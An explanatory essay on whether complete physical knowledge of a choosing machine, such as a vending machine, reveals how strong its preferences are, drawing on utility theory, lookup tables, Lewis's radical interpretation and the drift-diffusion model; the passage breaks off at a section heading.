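# Can complete physical knowledge of a choosing machine reveal how strong its preferences are?

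## What it means for a preference to have a size

Strength of preference is how much more someone wants one thing than another, not just which of the two they want. People often talk about preferences this way, saying that one diner would slightly rather have the fish and another will leave if it has run out. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether this "how much" is a real quantity and, if it is, how anyone could measure it. The same dispute arises more sharply for machines that make choices, because an engineer can open a machine and record everything inside it, which nobody can yet do with a person.

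A choosing machine is any physical system that takes in a set of options and outputs one of them. One example is a vending machine that decides which drink to pour, and pours tea when both tea and coffee are in stock. Suppose an engineer has its full circuit diagram, the contents of every memory cell and the laws that govern how its state changes. From these she can work out its policy, which is what it would choose in every situation it could face. It is much less clear that she knows whether the machine prefers tea slightly or overwhelmingly, or what fact about the machine such a claim would describe.

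### Rankings

The easiest thing for an observer to get from the machine's choices is a ranking, which orders the options from best to worst but doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. Suppose the menu now includes cocoa as well as tea and coffee. The three drinks form a ranking if the machine can compare any two of them (economists call this completeness) and if, when it prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, it also prefers tea to coffee (transitivity).

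A utility function assigns numbers to options to represent a system's preferences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on how economists model choice, explains the idea with an agent named Jill, who lists foods on lined paper, putting better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. Any numbers assigned to the rows will represent her preferences if they increase up the page. For the vending machine, 3 for tea, 2 for cocoa and 1 for coffee make one such function, and 1,000, 2 and 1 make another that is just as good. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so the jump from 2 to 1,000 has no meaning. Tea's higher utility also doesn't cause the machine to pour it.

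Even ranking a chooser's preferences requires knowing what information it had about its options, as well as what it chose. Romeo drinks poison when he could have eloped with Juliet, but this doesn't show that he preferred death, because he thought she was already dead. Similarly, if a vending machine pours tea because a faulty sensor registers the coffee tank as empty, this doesn't show that it prefers tea to coffee. We will therefore assume that the machine's sensors work.

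Most nineteenth-century economists assumed that preferences involved more than a ranking of options. They thought that people pursued pleasure and that differences in the amount of pleasure drove their decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* traces the move away from this view to Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to the ranking because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts how Pareto's followers, among them John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen, recovered the essentials of the theory of consumer demand from the ranking alone. Hicks then ruled out any concept that depended on more than the ranking. Under that rule, saying that someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more than she prefers tea to herbal tea has no defined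 meaning.

Whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's is a separate question. The best-known source for the view that it cannot is *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), by the British economist Lionel Robbins. Robbins was responding to a popular argument for redistribution, that an extra pound gives a poor man more satisfaction than it gives a rich man, so moving pounds from rich to poor raises the total. He replied that neither observation nor introspection could test whether one man's satisfaction was greater than another's, and that anyone who made the comparison was adding a value judgement to the economics.

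### Numbers from lotteries

By then there was already a way to measure preferences numerically again, though few economists had noticed it. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey saw that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than choices between sure things. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its standard form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

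The engineer can assign sizes to preferences using lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. She gives tea a utility of 1 and coffee a utility of 0, then lets the machine choose between cocoa for certain and a lottery that yields tea with probability *p* and coffee otherwise. When *p* is 0.5, the machine takes the cocoa. When *p* is 0.99, it takes the lottery. Somewhere in between, say at 0.9, it is indifferent. If the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, then this lottery has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and so does cocoa. The engineer can assign a utility to every other drink on the menu in the same way.

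This works only for a chooser that meets certain conditions. There must always be a point of indifference (continuity). When two lotteries differ in a single prize, the chooser must prefer the one with the better prize (independence). It must also treat a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles as equal to a simple gamble with the same overall odds. Continuity is a demanding condition, because it requires someone who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow fatal torture, to accept some gamble between the $100 and the torture in place of a sure $10. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser that meets all the conditions has a utility function whose averages match its choices among lotteries.

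The theorem does not guarantee a unique set of numbers. If all three numbers are multiplied by 50 and then increased by 10, tea stands at 60, cocoa at 55 and coffee at 10. The lottery is now worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55, which still equals the value of cocoa. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant is called rescaling, and it changes no choice between any options or lotteries. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly differ in their zero and in the size of a degree, and neither is the correct scale.

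With only tea and coffee on the menu, lotteries can't measure how strongly the machine prefers tea. The engineer chose the 1 and the 0 herself, and any other pair of numbers that ranks tea higher is a rescaling of hers. The machine's choices determine a number only when there is a third drink, as with the 0.9 for cocoa.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Ramsey wanted to infer the chooser's own probabilities as well as its utilities. He looked for an "ethically neutral" event, one the chooser does not care about for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* sets out the derivation. If the chooser prefers tea to coffee but is indifferent between "tea if the event happens, coffee if not" and the same bet with the drinks swapped, it must give the event a probability of one half. If it is also indifferent between "*w* if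 the event happens, *z* if not" and "*x* if it happens, *y* if not", where *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* are any four drinks, the halves cancel. This leaves *U*(*w*) + *U*(*z*) = *U*(*x*) + *U*(*y*), and therefore *U*(*w*) − *U*(*x*) = *U*(*y*) − *U*(*z*). The observer has thus learned from choices that two gaps in utility are equal.

The neutral event is hard to find in practice. When Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel ran the procedure on people in the 1950s, their subjects cared whether a coin landed heads or tails. The experimenters eventually used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces to derive utilities for small sums of money, but according to Baccelli and Mongin the data never settled whether the theory was right.

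### Whether the lottery numbers measure strength

Reading the 0.9 as a strength of preference faces a serious objection. Suppose that cocoa lies halfway between tea and coffee, but the machine strongly avoids gambles. It might then require a 90 per cent chance of tea before giving up a sure cocoa, and the procedure would return 0.9 even though the correct value was 0.5. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa pressed this point in 1957, and Baccelli and Mongin think it correct. The conditions behind the theorem are about choices among gambles, and none concerns the size of a preference. The resulting numbers may therefore reflect only attitudes to risk, and reading them as strengths requires a further premise.

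Choices fix the utility numbers up to rescaling only if we adopt the convention of scoring a lottery by its average utility. A machine that scored lotteries by the exponential of that average would make all the same choices. Comparing gaps directly also requires a convention. An observer who knows only that the step from coffee to cocoa equals the step from cocoa to tea can write the drinks as 1, 2 and 3, with equal differences, or as 2, 4 and 8, with equal ratios.

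How often a chooser picks one option over another does not always show how strongly they prefer it, although people do waver more when they care less. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the counterexample of a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and also between the pony and a fancier bicycle, but never hesitates between the two bicycles. If wavering meant a small gap in preference and never hesitating meant a large one, the small gaps between the pony and each bicycle would have to add up to the large gap between the bicycles.

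In 1955 Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who has a toaster and a waxer and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice is evidence of which trade she considers the bigger improvement, and it involves no gamble. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that, of the kinds of choice Suppes considered, only this one is both a real choice and evidence about the size of a preference. The inference assumes that the appliance she keeps doesn't affect the value of the one she trades. A decade later, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried this method.

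### Three things "magnitude" can mean

Someone who asks how much the machine prefers tea may be after any of three quantities, and rescaling treats them differently.

A gap ratio is the size of one preference gap relative to another within the same system. With tea at 60, cocoa at 55 and coffee at 10, the gap between cocoa and coffee is 45 and the gap between tea and cocoa is 5, so the ratio is nine. On the original scale the gaps were 0.9 and 0.1, and the ratio was also nine. The two ratios must match because the added constant cancels when one utility is subtracted from another, and the multiplier cancels when one gap is divided by another. Choices among lotteries can therefore determine gap ratios, given the convention about averages.

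A zero point divides good options from bad ones. If tea is at 5 and coffee is at −5, coffee looks bad. Adding 10 to both puts them at 15 and 5, so both look good, but the machine still makes the same choices. For the same reason, an option with twice the number is not twice as good, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Philosophers have tried to define a zero from preferences. Under one proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state of affairs is good if it is better than its negation; under another, it is good if it is better than something neutral. Under the first proposal, coffee is bad for a machine that would rather pour nothing. But that makes the empty cup the zero point by definition, and someone with a different idea of "good" need not accept it.

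A shared unit is a measure for comparing preference gaps in two different systems. Suppose one machine has tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and a second has tea at 100 and coffee at 0. Dividing the second machine's numbers by 100 changes none of its choices and gives it the same numbers as the first, so the original numbers don't show that it wants tea a hundred times as much. A shared unit has to come from something other than the two sets of choices, either a rule for comparing systems or some further fact about them. Robbins was talking about this shared unit, and one can agree with him about it while thinking that the ratios of gaps within one system are measurable.

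### Unknowable or non-existent

Suppose the engineer inspects the whole machine and finds no strength of preference. The machine may still prefer tea by a definite amount that its wiring doesn't reveal. In that case, complete physical knowledge leaves out a fact about the machine, just as a list of the finishing order in a race leaves out the gaps between the runners. Or the machine may only rank its drinks, with no fact about how much it prefers one to another, just as there is no fact about how much more alphabetical "apple" is than "bear". In that case, the engineer has missed nothing, and the question of how strong the preference is wrongly assumes that there is an amount to find.

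Economists ran these two claims together for decades. Baccelli and Mongin separate them as two tenets of the doctrine of rankings: that preferences are only dispositions to order options, and that choices only inform an observer about that order. The first implies the second, since choices can't reveal strengths that don't exist, but the second doesn't imply the first. Pareto allowed that a consumer can know whether one improvement satisfies him more than another, but set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. Allen wrote in 1935 that differences in the intensity of preference could not be expressed in acts of choice, and that only introspection, or asking people, could support them. Neither man was denying that preferences have strengths. Hicks's rule sounds more like a denial, but Baccelli and Mongin find it unclear whether the school meant a truth about the word "preference"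 or just a restriction that suited its theory. If it was just a restriction, the theory's success in explaining demand without strengths is no evidence that people lack them.

The two claims can also be true of some of the three quantities and not others. One can consistently hold that gap ratios exist and can be found, that there is no natural zero, and that a shared unit exists but no one can find it.

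All of these writers were arguing about people, and their only evidence was what people chose and reported. The engineer can also examine the machine's wiring. A quantity that can't be inferred from choices might be stored in a register, as one number per drink, and she could read it there. Or she might find a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output, with no calculation in between and no number for tea.

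## The argument from the lookup table

Suppose the engineer opens a second vending machine and does find a lookup table. A memory chip holds one row for every menu the machine could face, and each row lists the drink to pour. The machine checks which drinks are in stock, finds the matching row and pours the drink listed there. If the only drinks are coffee, cocoa and tea, four menus offer a choice of two or more drinks.

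| Drinks in stock | Entry |
|---|---|
| coffee, cocoa | cocoa |
| coffee, tea | tea |
| cocoa, tea | tea |
| coffee, cocoa, tea | tea |

The chip holds the machine's whole policy, so the engineer knows far more than an economist who watches a few purchases and has to guess the rest. She still has no number for any of the drinks. This is the basis of an argument that complete physical knowledge need not reveal how strong a machine's preferences are:

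1. The physical make-up of the table fixes its entries, and fixes nothing else about what the machine prefers.
2. The entries are the machine's choices.
3. Those choices fit many different assignments of magnitude to the machine's preferences.
4. So someone could know every physical fact about the machine without learning how strongly it prefers one drink to another.

The argument is not usually credited to any one author. The most similar arguments come from blog debates among economists over whether anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. Those debates were about people and did not involve lookup tables.

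One could object that the first premise is too strong, because a chip has many physical properties besides the words stored on it. The cell for tea might hold a slightly higher voltage than the cell for cocoa, and the machine might take a microsecond longer to reach the last row than the first. The engineer knows these facts too, but neither is a plausible measure of how much the machine prefers tea. The voltage makes no difference to which drink comes out, and the delay depends on where the manufacturer happened to put the row. The second premise assumes that a table can have preferences, which is open to doubt.

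### Three drinks and two sets of numbers

Many sets of utilities fit the four entries, as is true of any ranking. For example, coffee, cocoa and tea could have utilities of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 2 and 100. Everything on the chip fits both sets equally well, but the step from cocoa to tea is as big as the step from coffee to cocoa in the first set and 98 times as big in the second.

Even the ranking goes slightly beyond what is on the chip. Each row has room for only one drink, so it can't record a tie. The machine might be indifferent between cocoa and tea, and "tea" might be in the row only because something had to go there. *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (Elliott, 2021), a paper on whether choices determine beliefs and desires, counts this among the long-standing problems with inferring preferences from behaviour. From here on, we assume that the machine has no ties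 between drinks.

### Adding rows for lotteries

So far the lookup table contains only choices between certain outcomes. Suppose the chip has nine more rows, in which the machine can have cocoa for certain or a lottery that yields tea with probability *p* and coffee otherwise, with *p* rising from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The table below shows the chip's entries and what a machine that scored each lottery by its average utility would choose using either set of numbers above.

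| Chance of tea in the lottery | Entry on the chip | Choice with utilities 1, 2, 3 | Choice with utilities 1, 2, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | cocoa | cocoa | lottery |
| 0.5 | cocoa | tie | lottery |
| 0.6 | cocoa | lottery | lottery |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | lottery | lottery | lottery |

Both sets of numbers now fail. With 1, 2 and 3, cocoa lies halfway between coffee and tea, so the machine should already take the lottery when the chance of tea is 0.6. With 1, 2 and 100, even a one-in-ten chance of tea gives the lottery an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, which is well above cocoa's 2.

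The actual entries switch between 0.6 and 0.7, which places cocoa between 0.6 and 0.7 of the way from coffee to tea. The step from coffee to cocoa is therefore between 1.5 and 2.33 times the step from cocoa to tea. The engineer has derived this range for the gap ratio from a chip that stores no number for cocoa.

She has no unit of utility. Utilities of 0, 0.65 and 1 fit all thirteen rows, but so do 0, 65 and 100, and so do 1, 2.3 and 3. These sets are rescalings of one another, so no further row about the three drinks could fit one set but not the others.

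A list of choices can therefore sometimes yield more than a ranking. The economist David R. Henderson came close to denying this on Econlib (2015), where he argued that utility is only an ordering and challenged his readers to state the difference between 1st and 4th. A reader called roystgnr answered with a lottery. If he is in 4th place and values a 25 per cent chance of moving to 1st as much as a 50 per cent chance of moving to 2nd, then the gap between 1st and 4th is twice the gap between 2nd and 4th. He added that this method doesn't allow comparisons between people, because rescaling a person's utilities leaves all such observations unchanged.

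The margin shrinks as the table grows. With steps of 0.01, the chip would need 99 lottery rows, which would fix cocoa's utility to within a hundredth. A finite table of strict choices can never narrow the range to a single number. Davidson and Suppes derived exact utilities from a finite set of outcomes, but their conditions forced the outcomes to be equally spaced in utility, as Baccelli and Mongin explain. Davidson and Suppes also worked from cases of indifference, which this chip cannot record.

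The third premise therefore needs to be more precise. It is true of the unit whatever the table contains, but of the gap ratio only if the table has no lotteries or there is some reason not to treat the lottery choices as evidence of strength.

### Whether the switch records strength or caution

Luce and Raiffa objected that choices among gambles may reflect only an attitude to risk. Suppose the strength of the machine's preference runs from 0 for coffee to 1 for tea, and the utility guiding its gambles is the square root of that strength. The chip's utility of 0.65 for cocoa then corresponds to a strength of 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225. This machine switches at the same point as one whose utility and strength are equal, so the two have identical tables.

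Both readings fit the same thirteen rows, but they disagree about which step matters more to the machine. If utility is strength, the step from coffee to cocoa is bigger, at 0.65 against 0.35 for the step from cocoa to tea. If utility is the square root of strength, the step from cocoa to tea is bigger, at 0.5775 against 0.4225.

The engineer might look to rows that involve no gamble, similar to the choice of the housewife who could trade in one of two appliances. Suppose a customer is holding a coffee and a cocoa, and the machine may replace either the coffee with a cocoa or the cocoa with a tea. If the machine makes the bigger improvement, it will replace the coffee if utility is strength, and the cocoa if utility is the square root of strength, so one extra row would settle which is the case. Suppes and Winet also suggested asking how much the chooser would pay for each replacement, and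 the chip could hold rows for this too, with coins in place of a second drink.

However, a sceptic can always read the new row as one more ranking. If the machine replaces the coffee, the customer ends up with two cocoas rather than a coffee and a tea. Perhaps the machine ranks the first pair above the second just because it favours matching drinks, in which case the row is no evidence of the size of either improvement. To rule this out, the engineer must assume, as in the housewife's case, that neither item affects the value of the other. Payments need a similar assumption, that the machine values coins the same way whatever drink goes with them. Baccelli and Mongin note that theorists can state extra conditions under which lottery utilities also measure preference differences, but they leave open whether such conditions have any plausible meaning or are just a formal fix.

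So the table constrains the strength of the machine's preferences once the engineer adopts a principle connecting choices with strength, but different principles yield different strengths from the same rows. The argument's defender can fairly say that the chip does not contain the principle. The opponent can reply that measurement always needs such a principle, and that a thermometer's mercury doesn't contain a theory of heat either.

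### Many programs, one table

Another version of the argument starts with machines that do calculate and converts them into lookup tables. Suppose four manufacturers each write a program for the vending machine.

- The first program is an evaluator, meaning that it computes a number for each option and picks the highest. It stores 0 for coffee, 0.65 for cocoa and 1 for tea, and it scores lotteries by their averages.
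- The second works in the same way but stores 0, 65 and 100.
- The third stores 0, 0.4225 and 1, and takes the square root of each number before averaging.
- The fourth is a set of bare if-then rules. If tea is available for certain, pour tea. If the choice is between cocoa and coffee, pour cocoa. If it is between cocoa and a lottery, take the lottery when the chance of tea is at least 0.7, and otherwise pour cocoa.

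Each manufacturer now runs its program on all thirteen possible inputs, records the outputs in a table and throws the program away. Programmers do this with small functions when they want to save computing time. All four tables have the same thirteen entries, so once they are stored on identical chips, nobody could tell from a chip which program it came from.

The information lost in compiling depends on which programs one compares. The evaluators with 0.65 and 65 differ only by a rescaling, which on the usual view of utility is no difference in preference. The evaluators with 0.65 and 0.4225 differ in the ratio of the gaps between their stored numbers, and if those numbers are strengths, compiling the programs has destroyed a real difference. The rule-based program never had a number for cocoa, and the 0.7 it contains is only a threshold for the chance of tea.

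The manufacturer's records may still show which program a chip came from, and someone who knows every physical fact will know this history too. It helps only if a machine's origin bears on its present preferences. If it does, two machines could have chips identical in every particle and make the same choices forever, while one preferred tea to cocoa more strongly than the other. Anyone who finds that absurd should accept the opening premise even if "physical make-up" includes the past.

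The argument does not extend to the machine as it was before the manufacturer threw the program away. An engineer who examined it before then would have found 0.65 or 0.4225 in memory, and the example of the lookup table gives her no reason to ignore that number.

### From "need not" to "cannot"

If the argument works, it shows that complete physical knowledge of at least one possible machine would not reveal how strong its preferences are. It doesn't show that this is true of every machine.

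Economists' debates about people tend to skip this step. Craig Richardson, one of Henderson's readers on Econlib, imagined that Joe would give up three bananas for one cookie while Mary would give up only one. These rates don't show how much either of them cares about the two foods, because Mary might be on a diet that leaves her indifferent to both. Richardson added, "There is no blinking number inside to tell us." That is reasonable to say of Joe and Mary, at least for now, but a vending machine may have such a number inside.

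The argument needs a further premise to get from "need not" to "cannot", namely that only choices fix preferences. Two machines that would choose alike in every situation must then have the same preferences, whatever goes on inside them. Compilation shows that for every evaluator with a finite list of inputs, there is a lookup table that makes the same choices. (If the evaluator has a memory, the table needs a row for each possible history of inputs.) The table's preferences have no strength beyond what its entries fix, so neither do the evaluator's, and the 0.65 in the evaluator's register is just a step in a calculation.

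A commenter called david came close to stating this premise in a follow-up discussion on Econlib, when he described the economists' method of revealed preference. On his account, people don't "have" either ranked or measurable utilities. Observers assign them a utility function based on their choices, and those choices limit how many functions fit.

If only choices fix preferences, and choices leave a magnitude open, then nothing fixes that magnitude. Complete physical knowledge can't reveal it because it doesn't exist. Some people who use the premise that only choices fix preferences may not want this consequence. Anyone who believes in a definite strength that physics leaves out must reject the premise, because they believe something other than choices fixes that strength. One commenter on Murphy's *Cardinal vs. Ordinal Utility* (2015), a blog post defending Henderson, made a similar argument,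 claiming that even a complete map and replica of someone's neural activity would leave an observer guessing about that person's inner state. His argument depends on the privacy of experience and would not need a lookup table.

Another commenter there, Harold, defended the opposite possibility by arguing that our inability to measure satisfaction today doesn't show that it lacks a size. Someone whose only ruler is a yard long can't tell one inch from two, but two inches are still twice as long as one. This is a good reply when the problem is a poor instrument, but it doesn't apply to the lookup table, because the engineer already knows everything physical about the chip and a finer measurement would add nothing.

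*IUC in the ICU* (2006), a blog post on comparing utilities between people, offers another argument for "cannot", one that doesn't rely on choices. It accepts that every choice has a chemical cause in the brain but denies that satisfying a preference is a quantity of any chemical. A fighter in agony at the end of a battle may still value having fought well. On this view, satisfaction is how closely a life matches the pattern a person wants for it, and that match has no scientific unit. But the post also allows that people somehow balance their conflicting impulses. If they do, their choices among lotteries could reveal that balance, so the argument works better against a shared unit than against gap ratios. It also relies on the complexity of human motives, which a machine with one stored number per drink lacks.

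### Lewis and the physical facts about Karl

Whether only choices determine preferences is part of a wider problem in the philosophy of mind. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis 1974) imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and nothing else about him. This includes every mass and charge in his body, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. The task is to work out from these facts what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis wanted to know how, and to what extent, the physical facts determine the mental ones, not how an investigator could work them out in practice.

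Lewis presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their beliefs or desires. He held that anything the physical facts leave open is indeterminate. Applied to the chip, this means its preference for tea cannot have a definite strength hidden from someone who knows all the physical facts. If those facts allow two values, neither is the true one.

He proposed six principles to connect the physical facts with the mental ones. Four of them deal wholly or partly with language, and a vending machine that says nothing gives them no work to do. The other two are these:

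- The Rationalization Principle requires an interpreter to give Karl beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for how he moves. If his arm goes up, then raising it should have had at least as high an expected utility, by his own lights, as anything else he could have done.
- The Principle of Charity requires an interpreter to give Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which in practice means those the interpreter would have had after a life like his. Karl may like raw eel when the interpreter doesn't, but their values should be traceable, at least roughly, to a common stock.

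Lewis did not think that choices alone fix preferences. Choices enter his account through Rationalization, and Charity adds a constraint that choices don't supply. A worked example in Elliott's paper shows why Lewis needed more than choices. It involves three ways the world might be that neither an agent's evidence nor its behaviour can tell apart. One agent gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values them at 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values them at 7, 7 and 5. The average value, weighted by probability, is 4.2 ÷ 0.6 = 7 for both. If the agents agree about everything else, they will make the same choices whatever evidence they receive, even though the first agent most values the third possibility, which the second agent values least and considers impossible.

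The vending machine can have the same trouble. Its lottery rows fix cocoa's utility at about 0.65 only if the machine uses the stated probabilities unchanged. If it squares every stated chance of tea, it treats 0.65 as 0.4225, and a machine with a utility of 0.4225 for cocoa will switch at the same point. For this reason, Suppes complained that choices among lotteries measure utility only if the chooser's own probabilities match the stated ones. Rows based on Ramsey's ethically neutral event could reveal the distortion, but they would not address the separate worry about attitudes to risk.

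These cases are a problem for the premise that only choices determine preferences. Elliott concludes that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires, even for a perfectly rational agent. If he is right, the premise rules out much more than facts about how strong preferences are, because it also leaves no fact about which of the two agents in his example likes what. Someone could accept that, or could restrict the premise to machines too simple to have beliefs, in which case it would no longer cover every choosing machine. Elliott also rejects the assumption that what an agent would choose from some other menu always reveals its present preferences, because it fits badly with any plausible account of how beliefs change. An agent that learns its menu has shrunk may learn other things too, and its choice then reflects its new beliefs.

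But Charity does not help much with the chip. On the original four rows, utilities of 1, 2, 3 and of 1, 2, 100 both satisfy Rationalization perfectly. An interpreter who is mildly fond of tea will find the first set more reasonable, and one who is devoted to it may prefer the second, so the strength of the preference seems to come from the interpreter. Lewis anticipated the complaint that Charity relies on our own opinions, and asked whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair answer about Karl, whose upbringing resembles ours in many ways, but a memory chip has no upbringing to reason from. Lewis could also have denied that the chip has desires at all, since he meant his principles as a theory of persons.

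Lewis's approach gives more support to the gap ratio. He allowed desires to come in degrees, with the zero and the unit "fixed arbitrarily", so he never expected the physical facts to supply a natural unit. But he took the degree of a desire to be whatever plays the right part in our common-sense theory of people, and he thought the core of that theory was that people maximise expected utility. If that is what strength of desire means, then the number that governs Karl's gambles is the strength of his desire, whether or not it is also the square root of some other quantity. The objection about risk succeeds only if "strength" has a meaning independent of this theory, such as a felt intensity or a comparison between improvements.

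Lewis accepted some indeterminacy where no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he did not believe that two different interpretations could both fit all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that some principle was still missing. This is a statement of faith, which he called a "credo", and it doesn't identify the missing principle.

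One place to look for it is inside the machine. None of the six principles mentions how Karl's brain gets from what he sees to how he moves, even though the physical data include all of this. The wiring matters more in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983), where an interpretation assigns attitudes to the momentary physical states of a whole kind of creature. Lewis's example is a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If a defect in one calculator stops the state from having its usual effects, the register still contains that number.

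He thought the same of people. Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that plays the role of that desire in human beings generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. This view contradicts the premise that only choices fix preferences. Suppose one of the evaluators leaves the factory with a jammed valve and pours coffee whatever it computes. Its outputs match those of a table with "coffee" in every row that offers coffee, but by Lewis's reasoning the 0.65 in its register means the same as it does in every other machine of that model.

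## The view that a computing mind's preferences can be modelled

The engineer who finds 0.65 in the jammed evaluator's register has learned something no record of its choices contains. People who think a computing mind's preferences can be measured start from cases like this. They can grant that a lookup table leaves some facts about preference strength unsettled and still deny that it is a good guide to machines that compute their choices. Two systems can have the same policy but differ internally, and one difference may be a quantity that functions as preference strength.

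The role that strength of preference plays is fairly easy to describe in people. If a diner badly wants the fish, we expect her to order it without much thought, to wait for it if the kitchen is slow, and to notice if the waiter writes down something else. Suppose a single quantity in her brain rose and fell with all of this and also caused it. Someone could still insist that the strength of her preference was something further, but they would need to explain what. Lewis reasoned in a similar way about degrees of desire.

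### What a stored number must do

A value variable is an internal quantity that stands for how good an option is and helps cause the choice. Many numbers in a machine vary from drink to drink without being value variables. For example, the vending machine may hold a price list, with tea at 1.50, cocoa at 1.20 and coffee at 1.00, that matches the machine's order of preference. If the program that selects a drink never reads the list, the prices have nothing to do with what the machine prefers. The engineer can test this by overwriting the numbers. The machine still pours tea after she raises cocoa's price to 2.00, but it switches to cocoa when she changes cocoa's value in the evaluator's register from 0.65 to 1.2.

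The number in the register affects the machine's choice, but its size may not matter much. When the machine chooses between drinks it is certain to get, only the order of their numbers matters, and its choices among lotteries could reflect caution about risk as well as strength of preference. The case for treating the numbers as strengths of preference is much stronger if other processes in the machine use the same numbers and respond to the difference between them.

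Effort is one such process. When the tea valve sticks, the machine might keep pumping for longer if tea's number is far above the next drink's. It might also take longer to choose when two drinks have similar numbers. If the circuit is noisy, the machine will sometimes pour the drink with the lower number, and it will do so more often when the gap is small. The number might also govern learning. Many learning programs store an expected value for each option and, after each outcome, move it part of the way towards the value they received. With a learning rate of 0.1, a program whose estimate for cocoa is 0.65 and which receives 1 will revise the estimate to 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.685. If it receives 0.65, the estimate will stay the same.

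Each of these effects could have some other cause. The machine might pump for longer because the syrup is thick, or choose slowly because a sensor is slow. But such causes are much less likely to explain all the effects if the engineer raises cocoa's number by 0.2 and the machine then pumps longer for cocoa, chooses it over coffee faster and with fewer slips, and makes a bigger revision when a cup of cocoa turns out to be bad. Similarly, physicists trust temperature because thermometers that work on different principles agree.

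A lookup table could imitate the outward signs if the manufacturer added a column of delays, a column of pumping times and a random number generator for the errors. But no single entry would control them all. To make the table behave as if cocoa had become more valuable, the engineer would have to rewrite the delays, pumping times and error rates in every row that offers cocoa, whereas in the evaluator she would change only one number.

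### The drift-diffusion model

Hesitation and error are the easiest of these effects to treat mathematically, because one well-studied model covers both. In the drift-diffusion model, a chooser with two options adds up noisy evidence until the total favours one option strongly enough. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, trace the model to a statistical test that George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently in the 1940s, for deciding between two hypotheses as soon as the data were reliable enough. Psychologists later used the model to describe how fast and how accurately people make simple judgements, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. No other procedure for such tasks reaches a given accuracy in less time on average.

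Suppose that the vending machine has tea and coffee in stock and chooses in this way. It keeps a running total *x* that starts at zero. The total changes according to

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

where *v* is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for tea comes in, and *s* is the size of the noise. The term d*W* is a random step with an average of zero and a variance of d*t*. If the total reaches +*a*, the machine pours tea, and if it reaches −*a*, it pours coffee. After *t* seconds without a decision rule, the drift would have moved the total by *vt*, while the noise would typically have moved it by about *s*√*t*. The drift grows faster than the noise, so a machine with a higher bound makes fewer errors but takes longer.

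To connect this with preference, we assume that the drift is proportional to the difference in value between the two drinks. If tea is the better drink, *v* is positive. The chance that the machine pours it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

and the mean time it takes to decide is

*T* = (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*/*s*²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The formula for the time follows from the one for the chance. The total moves by *v* per second on average, so its average final position is *vT*. But the total always finishes at +*a* or −*a*, so its average final position is also *aP* − *a*(1 − *P*), or *a*(2*P* − 1). Setting the two equal and dividing by *v* gives the mean time, because 2*P* − 1 equals tanh(*av*/*s*²).

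With the noise and the bound both set at 1 and time in seconds, a weak and a strong preference for tea look like this:

| | Weak preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Drift *v* | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of pouring tea | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| Mean decision time | 0.99 seconds | 0.48 seconds |

The times exclude how long the machine takes to read the menu and open a valve. A drift ten times as large only halves the decision time, because noise alone would carry the total to one of the bounds. With no preference, the machine would take *a*²/*s*², or one second, and would pour tea in half of its choices.

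An observer cannot tell how large the drift is from accuracy alone. If the machine with the weak preference had a bound of 10 instead of 1, it would also pour tea 98.2 per cent of the time, but it would take 48 seconds to decide. An observer who records both choices and times can find the ratio of drift to noise without opening the machine. Suppose the machine pours tea 98.2 per cent of the time, after 0.482 seconds on average. The odds of tea are about 54.6 to 1, the natural logarithm of 54.6 is 4, and half of that is *av*/*s*² = 2. Dividing the mean time by tanh(2), which is 0.964, gives *a*/*v* = 0.5. Dividing 2 by 0.5 then gives *v*²/*s*² = 4, so *v*/*s* = 2.

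### How well the model fits

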